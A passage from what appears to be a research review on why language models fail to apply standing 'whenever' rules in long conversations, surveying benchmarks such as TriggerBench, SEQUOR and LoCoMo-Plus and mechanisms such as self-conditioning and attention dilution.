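Sinha and colleagues directly studied how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models handled the first step almost perfectly, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the main group, completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time.

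To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of errors rose, so length alone was not responsible. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but even these did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a history that contains errors makes further errors more likely.

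In the sneeze test, self-conditioning predicts that one "Bless you!" makes another more likely. This fits GPT-4o's test at 32,000 tokens, where two misses out of three could be one mistake and then a copy of it. But it doesn't explain well why agents often miss the third trigger after answering the first two correctly. By then the history contains only good examples, so the third trigger should be the one they are least likely to miss. Self-conditioning can explain why a failure continues, but something else has to cause the first miss. The test ends after the third trigger, so it can't show whether a miss there would have led to more.

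The arithmetic task also differs from the sneeze test in spacing. Its relevant answers come on consecutive turns, while thousands of tokens of shopping lists and trivia separate one sneeze from the next. A mistake in the previous reply probably influences an agent more than one made 60,000 tokens earlier.

Evidence from other kinds of conversation is mixed. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, a first reply that broke a requirement predicted further violations. In those conversations, the violation rate stayed between 67% and 69% on each of the next three turns. However, the original request was still in the conversation and could have kept provoking the same behaviour even if the earlier reply had no effect on the model.

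*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports experiments in which good behaviour was generally more durable than bad. Agents that followed a regulation in their first answer usually still followed it after a neutral request to double-check, in 80% to 100% of cases. Agents that had broken it often corrected themselves. The GLM model showed the reverse pattern, tending to abandon compliant answers and repeat violations. Copying earlier answers would not explain these differences, because it would preserve both kinds of answer equally well. In the trigger test, agents are less likely to correct a miss they haven't noticed, because a trigger such as a sneeze doesn't prompt them to review their answers as a request to double-check does.

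#### Everything else the model has written

By the third trigger, most of the model's earlier replies are unrelated to sneezing: confirmations, shopping lists and many lists of trivia answers. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that such accumulated output can draw a model's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of its input as it writes each token. In their measurements, as a conversation grew, the share of attention on the model's own earlier replies rose, the share on its initial instructions fell, and the share on the user's messages stayed about the same. Each new token also gave extra weight to tokens in similar positions in earlier replies, as though the model were following an old answer word by word.

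In eight environments, including a maze and a simulated shop, the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 68.9 when software periodically cleared most of it. The agent mainly needed to respond to what had just happened there. An agent with a standing rule would lose that rule if the software cleared the message containing it.

This could help explain why a model follows a rule less reliably while the rule is still in its context. The sneeze rule is in a user message, and if a roughly constant share of attention is spread over more and more user messages, each one may get less. That step is an inference, and attention weights are an imperfect guide to what determines a model's answer. The miss in the researchers' example is also hard to attribute to the model repeating its recent replies, which should produce something like a list of trivia answers. Instead, the model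 answered the sneeze with an ordinary "Bless you!" followed by health advice.

#### A sneeze that means something new

That example suggests a simpler possibility, that repeating the trigger changes its meaning and the model responds to the new meaning. One sneeze is a passing event, but someone who has sneezed three times may have a cold, and a helpful assistant might reasonably start to discuss colds and allergies.

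The results for tests run alone count against this as a general explanation. In those tests nothing came between the three triggers, so the repetition should have been most noticeable, yet the five larger models answered every trigger. The explanation also depends on the sneeze, only one of the seven scenarios. It might still contribute to misses when the rule is far back in the conversation or gone, because little else then makes the model more likely to offer a tissue than advice about allergies. The reply in the example also ignores the tester's opening request for extremely brief answers, as one would expect if the model had lost the start of the conversation.

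#### Instructions to forget

The reset statements that confused agents in the favourite-colour task could also lead a model to drop a rule that still applies. This would affect the third trigger most, because more resets may have come by then, and it wouldn't affect a test run on its own. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues don't report this mistake for the trigger task.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that models obey instructions to forget so thoroughly. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined conversations in which a user had pressed a false claim on the model. Telling the model to start afresh restored its normal accuracy in only two of 14 combinations of model and question set, and having the user withdraw the claim did no better. Removing or shortening the history worked much more reliably. An instruction to forget leaves the old text in the conversation, so in the trigger test several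 old rules and answers may remain alongside the current rule. These leftovers are at least as likely to cause errors as the model forgetting too much.

#### Models that reason before answering

Some of these effects may be weaker in current models. Sinha and colleagues found that versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task rather than merely continue the text. They also note that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may let the model approach each turn more independently.

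A model that pays little attention to its previous answers is less likely to repeat a "Bless you!", but it could also be worse at following a standing rule. If the rule has left the context window, those answers are the only remaining sign that the model should respond to a sneeze by offering a tissue.

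## When an agent misses the trigger, has it lost the rule or failed to connect the two?

When the rule is still inside the context window, a model that misses the trigger can usually still report the rule if asked. The best evidence comes from TriggerBench, in which Zhang and colleagues ended the same conversation in two ways, either with a trigger alone or with the trigger and a question about the earlier information. GPT-4o answered the question correctly at least 98% of the time, even at 100,000 tokens. At that length, it acted on the same information unprompted in fewer than 40% of cases. The model still had the information, so it failed at the later step of connecting the trigger with that information and speaking up.

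It is less clear how far this applies to "whenever I sneeze", because most TriggerBench users never ask for anything. They mention a fact, and the assistant has to infer that they will need a reminder.

### What TriggerBench asks of a model

Each scenario contains a constraint, which is the researchers' word for the earlier fact or rule, and a trigger that makes it matter. The scenarios come in five types:

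| Type | Scenarios | Earlier in the conversation | Trigger | What the assistant should say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 108 | The user is sharing a screen with a client | The user is about to open a personal banking page | Stop sharing first |
| Temporal grounding | 143 | At 13:30, the user says some cell samples must go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes | At 14:08, the user leaves for lunch | Move the samples first |
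| Logical adherence | 133 | The user must not place a takeaway order over $50 for two weeks | The user asks for an $85 sushi platter | The order breaks the limit |
| Attention recovery | 56 | The user breaks off writing a performance review to help with a maths problem | The maths problem is finished | Go back to the review |
| Safe coding | 48 | The user switches off an administrator check while debugging | The user asks to release the software | Restore the check first |

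Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 scenarios by hand and had a language model produce more like them. They then used GPT-4.1 to check that the constraint and trigger together produced the reminder and that the trigger alone did not in five attempts. They discarded 35 scenarios and kept 488.

These 488 scenarios produce 1,265 tasks, because each scenario also appears with an extra request attached to the trigger, and many appear in a version where the user has already dealt with the problem. The 440 scenarios outside safe coding each have a matching recall question. GPT-4o grades the replies and accepts any wording that conveys the reminder. On a sample of 104 replies, it agreed with one human annotator 94% of the time and with another 93% of the time.

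Unlike the sneeze rule, most of these constraints specify no response, and each trigger comes only once. But the models also had a very broad standing conditional instruction in the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. They were to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks, and to mention them when the situation called for it. To apply this instruction, a model has to recognise which of the user's many remarks has just become relevant.

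### Recall against unprompted action

For the comparison with recall, the researchers used the scenarios with no extra request and varied the conversation's length. The shortest version contained only the constraint and the trigger. The next was the ordinary dialogue, about 2,500 tokens on average, and the longer versions were padded with unrelated conversation to between 20,000 and 100,000 tokens.

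GPT-4o's rate of unprompted action fell from over 90% in the shortest version to under 40% in the longest, while its recall hardly changed. The rate for a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers fell from 96% to 44%.

Much of the decline came early. In the benchmark's main results, GPT-4o gave the reminder in only 63% of cases with plain triggers at the ordinary length. That figure includes coding scenarios, which the recall comparison leaves out, but it suggests that a few thousand tokens of ordinary conversation caused roughly half the decline. A model with a 128,000-token window should have no trouble reading 2,500 tokens.

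Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave the reminder in 98% of these cases at the ordinary length and 93% at 40,000 tokens, though it also gave many unnecessary reminders.

### The recall question is a cue

One objection is that asking about the constraint makes the task easier in ways that have little to do with memory. In one scenario, the user plugs a laptop charger into the wall by a conference-room projector. The recall question, "Where did you put the laptop charger?", repeats the word "charger" and calls for an immediate answer. When the user only packs up to leave, the model gets neither the word nor a question to answer. To respond well, it has to recall the charger, infer that the user is about to leave it behind, and judge that a reminder would be welcome.

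The gap between 98% and 40% may not be entirely a gap in memory. Some of it could come from weak inference or a tendency not to interrupt. TriggerBench can still be defended as a measure of behaviour, because the missing cue is what makes a task prospective, and real users don't announce that an earlier remark has become relevant.

The filtering also favoured recall. Zhang and colleagues kept a recall question only if a language model could answer it from the full ordinary-length dialogue, but for the unprompted tasks they gave the model only the constraint and the trigger. High recall at the ordinary length therefore partly reflects how they chose the questions. That selection cannot explain why the gap between the two rates widens as the conversation grows, because they applied neither check to the longer versions.

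The comparison rules out one explanation, that the model could no longer read the information. To find out which later step failed, a test could add a request for help that doesn't name the subject, such as "Is there anything I should do before I leave?" If a model mentioned the charger in reply, but not after the plain trigger, it was able to make the connection but didn't make it without being asked.

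### When the user asks for the reminder

Another experiment in TriggerBench comes closer to a standing instruction. It kept the same scenarios but added an explicit request to the user's original remark. For example, a user who had left a case of cameras on a rack at the far end of a train carriage also asked for a heads-up if they seemed to have forgotten it. The request didn't mention trains or getting off, so it gave no hint of the trigger.

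These are GPT-4.1's success rates, with nothing else added to the trigger:

| Type | Ordinary length, no request | Ordinary length, request | 40,000 tokens, no request | 40,000 tokens, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 57.4% | 100.0% | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Temporal grounding | 58.7% | 81.1% | 25.9% | 58.0% |
| Logical adherence | 96.2% | 99.2% | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| Attention recovery | 96.4% | 98.2% | 73.2% | 89.3% |

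In state tracking, one extra sentence from the user cut the number of misses at 40,000 tokens from 74 to 21 across the 108 scenarios. So an inability to find the remark or to see why it mattered did not cause most of the original misses.

Temporal grounding improved less, probably because the model also has to do arithmetic, and asking for a reminder doesn't make that easier. In the centrifuge example, it must add 45 minutes to 13:30 and infer that a lunch starting at 14:08 will probably run past 14:15.

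The request might help the model find the constraint later, or it might just make clear that the user wants to hear about it. A smaller experiment suggests that the second effect is important. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o in the system prompt to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance, its success on the same 100 plain triggers rose from 60% to 88%. In many of the original misses, GPT-4o had either made the connection without mentioning it or not looked for one. The new prompt also led to more unnecessary reminders.

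The sneeze rule leaves no such doubt about what the user wants. The success rates with a request are therefore a better guide to explicit rules than those without one, which are too pessimistic. Even with a request, success rates fell as the conversation grew. In state tracking, GPT-4.1 went from a perfect score at the ordinary length to missing one in five at 40,000 tokens, well within its context window.

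The conversations in the two tests also begin slightly differently. The main TriggerBench runs used a prewritten assistant reply to the constraint. When the model wrote that reply itself, it later acted on the constraint more often. In GoodAI's trigger test, the agent always writes its own confirmation of the rule, which may give it a slight advantage.

### Words that the rule and the trigger share

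Logical adherence barely declined as conversations got longer. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still acted correctly in about 90% of these scenarios, while its results on the other types collapsed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger repeating words from the rule. For example, a user who has set a limit on takeaway orders later asks for help placing an order.

To check, they removed common words from each trigger and constraint and counted the words the two still shared. Only 5% of pairs shared no words in logical adherence, compared with 94% in state tracking, 98% in temporal grounding and 96% in attention recovery. A measure of similarity in meaning gave similar results. In state tracking, for instance, the trigger was about as similar to the constraint as unrelated parts of the conversation were.

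This comparison is between types of scenario that also differ in other ways. In logical adherence, the user states an actual rule and then often tries to break it, which may be easier to notice than a mention of a cello in the boot of a taxi. Shared words are also not essential at short lengths, where GPT-4.1 got 96% of attention recovery scenarios right with almost none. It did much worse at 40,000 tokens.

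More direct evidence comes from *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), which had models answer questions about a single sentence hidden in a long text, after removing the words that the question and the sentence shared. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and *NoLiMa* reports that 11 other models fell below half their short-text scores.

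GPT-4o struggled at 32,000 tokens even with an explicit question when the wording didn't match. In TriggerBench, where questions usually named the object, its recall stayed near perfect at 100,000 tokens. The two tests are too different to compare precisely, but the matching words probably explain a good part of TriggerBench's high recall. They would also explain why the gap between recall and action is small in logical adherence, where the trigger supplies them too.

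By this standard, a distinctive quoted word such as "Achooo!" is about the easiest kind of trigger. The closest result in TriggerBench is probably GPT-4.1's 98.5% on logical adherence at 40,000 tokens, when the user had asked for a reminder. But a matching word doesn't guarantee a response. Claude 3 Opus missed some quoted triggers in GoodAI's test while the rule was still in its context window.

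Many useful rules are triggered by a kind of content rather than an exact phrase. A user who says "whenever I mention a price, convert it to euros" may later write "The flat is £900 a month", which contains neither "price" nor "euros". An agent that always responds to exact phrases could easily miss this. A test that uses only quoted triggers will therefore tend to overestimate how well an agent keeps such rules.

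It's unclear how often everyday triggers are that unhelpful. Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, had a language model write 48 scenarios modelled on TriggerBench, without checking the wording against a similarity measure. In 17% of the first batch and 29% of the second, the constraint fell in the half of the conversation least similar to the trigger. By that measure, the hard cases that dominate TriggerBench were a minority. Even in the other scenarios, a plain similarity search placed the constraint among its top five results only 55% of the time.

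### How a rule can be in view and have no effect

A rule in the context window is available to the model, but the other text there can dilute its effect, because attention works like a lookup that returns a blend of every entry instead of the single best match.

When the model is about to write a token, it compares its current position with each earlier token and gives each comparison a score. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the weight on token *i* is

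*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)].

The weights add up to one. The model then adds up the information held at all the tokens, in proportion to their weights. A real model does many of these lookups in every layer, but the arithmetic of a single one is enough to show the problem.

Suppose the sneeze rule takes up 24 tokens. If every token had the same score, the rule would receive about 1% of the attention weight in a 2,500-token conversation and 0.024% in a 100,000-token one. To receive half the weight, each of its tokens would have to score about 4.6 higher than the rest in the shorter conversation and 8.3 higher in the longer one. Each added token of shopping lists or trivia slightly raises the required margin. A trigger that repeats a distinctive word from the rule could plausibly produce a large margin, but one related to the rule only by inference is less likely to.

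Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made the best-known attempt to link attention to forgotten instructions. They gave two copies of a chatbot each its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they asked one copy a test question and scored its answer automatically. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to adopt the other copy's.

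Li, Liu and colleagues then measured how much attention a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to the system prompt. In the example they show, the share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, the share would have declined smoothly with every new token. So length alone doesn't explain the pattern, and new text from the other speaker seems to matter more than the model's own. They call attention decay a hypothesis because they had observed only that two declines happened together.

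Later work has supported parts of this account and complicated others. *Rhea* (2025) describes a model that was told to begin every reply with the letter "o" and did so in its first reply but not its second. The paper attributes this to attention spread too thinly, a shift towards recent content, and earlier errors that carry over. Thinly spread attention can hardly be the main cause after a single exchange. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departure from their original goal levelled off, although if attention were spread evenly, an instruction's share would keep shrinking as the conversation grew.

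*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tests the mechanism most directly. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same unrelated text, then measured how far the models' internal states still differed. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference after *t* tokens shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^(−α), with α between 0.55 and 0.7, so ten times as much text left between a fifth and just over a quarter of the difference. When Xiang increased attention to the prompt, the fading stopped or reversed, which is stronger evidence that declining attention causes the fading than a correlation between the two would be.

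Attention weights alone can be misleading. In the same experiments, trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it was, even though this passed on little information about the prompt. The measurements also stopped at about 2,000 tokens.

This kind of fading may do little harm to a triggered rule, though. If an always-on instruction such as "Always reply in French" steadily loses influence, the replies will sooner or later show it, but the sneeze rule has nothing to influence between sneezes. The shared text in Xiang's experiments also contained nothing that called for the prompt. A triggered rule only needs to come back when its trigger appears, and GPT-4o's recall at 100,000 tokens shows that a suitable message can bring back information long after it was last used. Attention decay therefore explains drifting style and language better than it explains a missed sneeze,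 where it mainly makes a weak trigger more likely to fail.

### Connections that nobody has stated

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on even looser connections. In its example, a user is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start watching a popular new television series. The user never stated a rule or asked for a reminder, but a good answer would take the exam into account.

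Language models wrote these pairs, people checked them, and software removed pairs that were too similar in wording or meaning. The researchers inserted the rest into long conversations from LoCoMo, an older benchmark that asks about facts mentioned earlier. With the whole conversation in view, GPT-4o used the earlier information in 21% of cases, compared with an average of 63% on LoCoMo's factual questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26% and 72%, respectively. *JustMem* (2026) reports a similar 21.7% from its own run with the full text.

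GPT-4o's 21% on LoCoMo-Plus is far below its 63% on TriggerBench's ordinary dialogues. The information in LoCoMo-Plus is vaguer, and Li, Guo and colleagues deliberately gave models no sign that they were testing memory, because real users give none. They also found that announcing the type of question changed the pattern of scores on LoCoMo. TriggerBench's system prompt tells models what to watch for, and GoodAI's tester announces a memory benchmark in its opening message. Both may therefore make agents look more attentive than they would be in ordinary use.

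Some of the clearest evidence that the connection is the weak point also comes from LoCoMo-Plus. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that writes notes about each passage, including situations in which it might matter later. A remark about a colleague's seafood allergy, for example, could carry a note about choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. When a new message matches a note, the system gives the passage to the model. With this help, GPT-4o scored 74.8%.

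The notes account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the notes attached to whole scenes, the system still scored 52.6%, so a short selection of passages was already much easier for GPT-4o to use than the full conversation. The notes added another 22 points. Several of the researchers also worked on LoCoMo-Plus, but *JustMem*, which is by a different team and selects passages differently, reached 62.6%. In both cases, models that seemed to ignore the user's situation could usually take it into account once software had found the right passage.

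A "whenever" rule already contains the kind of note that T-Mem has to generate, because the user says in advance when the information will matter. A missed sneeze is therefore harder to excuse than a tactless answer about television, since the model only has to recognise the condition when it occurs, not work out why the rule might be relevant.

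## How do long conversations and competing tasks affect compliance?

Long conversations and competing tasks both reduce compliance, and a short extra request in the message containing the trigger can reduce it as much as a very long conversation. In TriggerBench, Zhang and colleagues added such a request, about 30 tokens long, and GPT-4.1's rate of giving the reminder fell from 73% to 37%. Adding roughly 37,000 tokens of unrelated conversation instead lowered the rate only to 51%. Three other models were tested both ways, and each did about as badly with the short request as with the long conversation.

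Researchers use "distraction" for several different situations. The user may spend many turns on other subjects before the trigger comes. The assistant may have to do a hard task in the meantime, such as solving a competition maths problem. Or the triggering message may also ask for something else, as in "Achooo! Anyway, can you fix this formula?" GoodAI's sneeze test has many turns and a lot of text, but its filler is easy, and in the worked example the sneeze comes without another request.

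### Fifty turns under one instruction

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measures the decline in compliance from turn to turn across 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. A language model wrote the user's side by planning a day's activities for each of 200 imaginary people, then writing 50 questions that the person might ask during that day. The researchers used each set of questions in seven conversations, changing only the accompanying instructions.

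Canaverde and colleagues extracted the instructions from a public collection of a million real conversations and kept 1,446 that passed three filters. Each instruction had to make sense for at least 70% of 100 sample questions, models that weren't given the instruction had to break it most of the time, and several judging models had to agree on whether a reply obeyed it.

The first filter excludes nearly all triggered rules, because "whenever I sneeze" is irrelevant to a question about cooking or train times. Most of the examples in the paper are always-on, such as a ban on the word "and" or an order to end by thanking the user for asking. The user introduces them with phrases like "In every reply, abide by this rule". A few examples are conditional, such as one that tells the assistant to write "Okay here is what you requested" when it would otherwise apologise. *SEQUOR* doesn't report separate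 results for the conditional ones, so its scores describe how well models follow always-on instructions.

GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, checked each reply against every instruction in force. A turn counted as a success only if the reply satisfied them all. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, from the first turn to the fiftieth across 11 models. It leaves out two schedules in which the user changed the instructions every five turns.

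| What the user did | Average change | Smallest and largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one instruction at the start | −26 | 4.5 and 54.5 |
| Gave three instructions at the start | −38 | 16.5 and 62.0 |
| Replaced the instruction every 10 turns | −23 | 7.5 and 45.5 |
| Added an instruction every 10 turns, up to three | −65 | 40.0 and 93.5 |
| Added and replaced instructions at random | −27 | 9.0 and 48.0 |

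Even with one unchanging instruction, the models lost 26 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, lost 10.5, and the small open model Gemma3-4B lost 54.5. Larger models did not consistently lose less. In the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 12.5 points and the 235-billion-parameter model lost 16. GLM-4.7-Flash had the smallest drop, but a model with a low starting score has less room to fall. In the random schedule, only Gemini and the largest Qwen3 stayed above 70% throughout.

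Earlier replies can remind a model of a standing instruction, but they can also reduce compliance. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the Rhea system, reports such a reduction in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The software always put the standing instructions at the beginning of the model's input and varied only how it handled old replies. The model's adherence score was 6.63 when the software kept every earlier reply and 7.89 when it discarded them all. The instruction was equally prominent in both cases, so the old replies themselves must have lowered the score. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models copy their own mistakes.

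Context-window limits explain little of the decline in *SEQUOR*. With one instruction, the conversations averaged 41,000 tokens, and most models had windows of 128,000 to 256,000. GPT-oss-120B is a possible exception. It wrote so much that its conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50,000. The software dropped the oldest messages whenever a conversation outgrew the window, so some of the model's 35.5-point loss may come from conversations that no longer contained the instruction. In the random schedule, though, the user had given every active instruction within the previous 15 turns, and accuracy still fell by 27 points.

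The judge's mistakes don't explain the decline either. The judge, GPT-oss-120B, graded answers that other models had written to follow or break an instruction. It wrongly rejected 11.5% of the compliant answers and wrongly accepted 0.7% of the noncompliant ones, so a model that complied perfectly would score about 88%. If those error rates hold throughout a conversation, they make the decline look slightly smaller than it is, with a true fall of 30 points measured as about 26.

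Compliance falls much further in some models than in others when the conversation also pushes against the instruction. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, models developed 38 research briefs under pressure to improve them. With a Claude model as judge, the rate at which they broke constraints they could still restate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, every model's rate was higher, and a different model had the highest rate.

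### An old instruction or a long conversation?

When the user cancelled one instruction and gave another, average accuracy immediately returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long conversation evidently does not stop models from following a new instruction, and most of the decline comes as an instruction gets older.

Conversation length still seems to have some effect, because accuracy often fell faster after an instruction was replaced than it had after the first turn. The model follows a new instruction well at first, but late in the conversation the context also contains more old text and more old instructions.

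*SEQUOR* doesn't test whether a user could restore compliance by repeating the original instruction, because every replacement was a different instruction. A new instruction has the advantages of being near the end of the conversation and not having been broken in any earlier reply. Repeating the old instruction would also put it near the end, but the earlier lapses would still be there for the model to copy.

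In the sneeze test, too, the rule gets older as the conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* suggests that most agents would offer the tissue if the tester stated the rule late in a long conversation and sneezed soon afterwards. But always-on instructions apply at every turn, and age may affect compliance differently when a rule has gone untriggered since it was stated.

### Several instructions at once

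Part of the 65-point fall when instructions accumulated occurred because the reply had to satisfy one instruction at turn 1 but three by turn 50. A model that followed each of three instructions 80% of the time, independently, would satisfy all three only 51% of the time.

The comparison with conversations that gave three instructions together is more informative, because the number of instructions is then the same. Conversations that added instructions gradually did worse as soon as the third one arrived, at turn 11 or turn 21 depending on the schedule. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier instructions or combining them with the new one. The user's wording may add to the difficulty. A message such as "In addition to the previous constraints, also follow this one" refers to the old instructions without repeating them, so the model has to find them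 and work out which still apply.

Mittal tested up to five formatting instructions within one prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini obeyed all five in 55% of replies when it only had to write a short paragraph, and in 32.5% when it also had to solve three arithmetic problems. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 95% to 75%. Each figure is based on only about 20 prompts. A model that followed each instruction about 80% of the time would be expected to obey all five in about 32.5% of replies, so the joint rate can make compliance look worse than most users would find it.

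Neither experiment shows how an agent would cope with several "whenever" rules, which would seldom all apply to the same message.

### Other tests over many turns

Few other multi-turn benchmarks are useful for studying triggered rules. *MultiChallenge* (2025) has an instruction-retention category of 69 conversations, in which the user gives general instructions at the start and expects the model to follow them throughout. Conversations across the whole benchmark average five turns and about 1,200 words, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026). That is too short to show much decline in compliance.

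*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) uses much longer conversations. Its benchmark, BEAM, tests ten abilities, including instruction following, in chats of 128,000 to 10 million tokens. *MemStrata* (2026) reports high scores on 30 of the benchmark's instruction-following questions, using chats of up to about a million tokens. Two retrieval systems averaged 0.917 and 0.864 out of 1, a difference of less than two questions. Both systems selected the passages that the model read, so the scores show that good retrieval can spare a model from reading most of a long conversation. They don't show whether the model could follow instructions while reading all of it.

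*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) comes closer to testing a conditional rule. Its Chinese dialogues run 12 to 76 turns, and some require the model to hold back because a precondition has not been met.

### Hard work before the trigger

The filler so far has been easy for the model to handle. To test more demanding filler, Zhang and colleagues used problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. They took 100 TriggerBench scenarios, 20 of each type, and paired each one with each of 30 AIME problems, which produced 3,000 conversations. The problem came between the constraint and the trigger, so the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved it, often at great length, before receiving the message that called for a reminder.

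The more the model had written while solving the problem, the less likely it was to give the reminder. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time after the shortest solutions (around 3,000 tokens) and about 40% of the time after the longest (around 50,000 tokens). Across the 30 problems, the correlation between the reminder rate and the logarithm of the average solution length was −0.91.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, accuracy falls by about the same amount each time the length doubles. The rate fell by 36 points from 3,000 to 50,000 tokens, which is about four doublings, or roughly nine points per doubling. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens would then lower accuracy about as much as going from 25,000 to 50,000.

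Zhang and colleagues suggest that the maths uses up a reserve of attention and that the reminder rate measures how much is left. Unlike a tired person, though, the model has finished the problem by the time the trigger arrives, and carries nothing over to the next reply except the text. This experiment carried over an unusual amount of text because the researchers changed the model's conversation format to preserve its full reasoning. Where software removes old reasoning, as in the Qwen3 runs described by Sinha and colleagues, the model would see only the written answer. The result therefore applies more to agents that keep their working in the context window than to an ordinary chat.

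The content of the text may matter as well as its length, since mathematical reasoning seemed to reduce compliance more than a similar amount of ordinary conversation. The same model gave the reminder in 62% of cases after about 40,000 tokens of ordinary conversation, but in about 44% after 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of mathematical reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different proportions of the five scenario types.

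### Does difficulty matter apart from length?

Hard problems also take longer, which makes the effects of difficulty and length hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. The model gave the reminder in 47.1% of 272 conversations after a correct solution and in 37.8% of 143 after an incorrect one. They call the difference statistically robust and take it as evidence that struggling with a problem reduces compliance beyond the effect of length.

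The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. If we treat every conversation as independent, the 95% interval around the 9.3-point gap runs from just below zero to about 19 points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same 30 problems and 100 scenarios recur throughout. Lengths also vary widely, and the gap could partly reflect longer solutions among the failures. At nine points per doubling, going from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens would by itself lower compliance by six or seven points.

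The gap between solved and failed problems went in the same direction in all five types of scenario, which gives the researchers' view some support. The overall gap was larger, at 61.2% against 41.5%, but that comparison includes all the short, easy problems among the successes. Difficulty may well have its own effect. A better test would compare a solved and a failed attempt at the same problem, with solutions of nearly the same length.

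### A second request in the same message

To create an overloaded trigger, Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated or loosely related request to the original message, which they left unchanged. The user who is about to open a banking page while sharing a screen also asks how long a rent payment takes to go through. The user who is leaving the cell samples to go to lunch also asks for five plant foods high in protein. A good reply both answers the added question and gives the warning.

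Most models answered the question but often left out the reminder. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave the reminder, across all 488 scenarios at ordinary length.

| Model | Trigger alone | Trigger with another request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 |
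| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 92.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 96.7 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 91.6 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the effect of the added request on GPT-5.2. Compliance fell by 25 points with no reasoning and by less than seven at high effort, though misses at high effort still rose from 9 to 41 out of 488. Working through the message before answering gives a model a chance to address both parts of it. Gemma3-27B lost less than eight points without reasoning, so reasoning is not the only thing that can limit the drop.

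A long conversation and a second request together lowered GPT-5.2's compliance by more than the sum of their separate effects. At high effort, the added request lowered its compliance rate by 6.6 percentage points and a 40,000-token conversation lowered it by 5.5. With both, the rate was 78%, rather than the roughly 86% expected from adding the two losses.

When the user had explicitly asked for the reminder, which brings these scenarios closer to a standing rule, a second request in the triggering message still hurt GPT-4.1 in every type:

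| Type | Ordinary length, trigger alone | Ordinary length, with another request | 40,000 tokens, trigger alone | 40,000 tokens, with another request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 100.0% | 60.2% | 80.6% | 40.7% |
| Temporal grounding | 81.1% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 32.9% |
| Logical adherence | 99.2% | 87.2% | 98.5% | 83.5% |
| Attention recovery | 98.2% | 73.2% | 89.3% | 23.2% |

Logical adherence is the closest match to the sneeze rule. In those tests, GPT-4.1 at 40,000 tokens missed 2 of 133 cases when the trigger came alone and 22 when it came with another request. A test that always presents the trigger alone could therefore give an agent a near-perfect score despite a fairly common failure.

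The collapse in attention recovery is harder to interpret. In the published example, the user has finished a maths problem and should go back to a performance review, but instead asks for a template for a different report. An assistant could reasonably assume that the user has chosen what to do next. This explanation fits the other types less well, because when the user asks about rent payments, their bank account still needs to be hidden from a client.

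#### Missing the trigger or setting it aside

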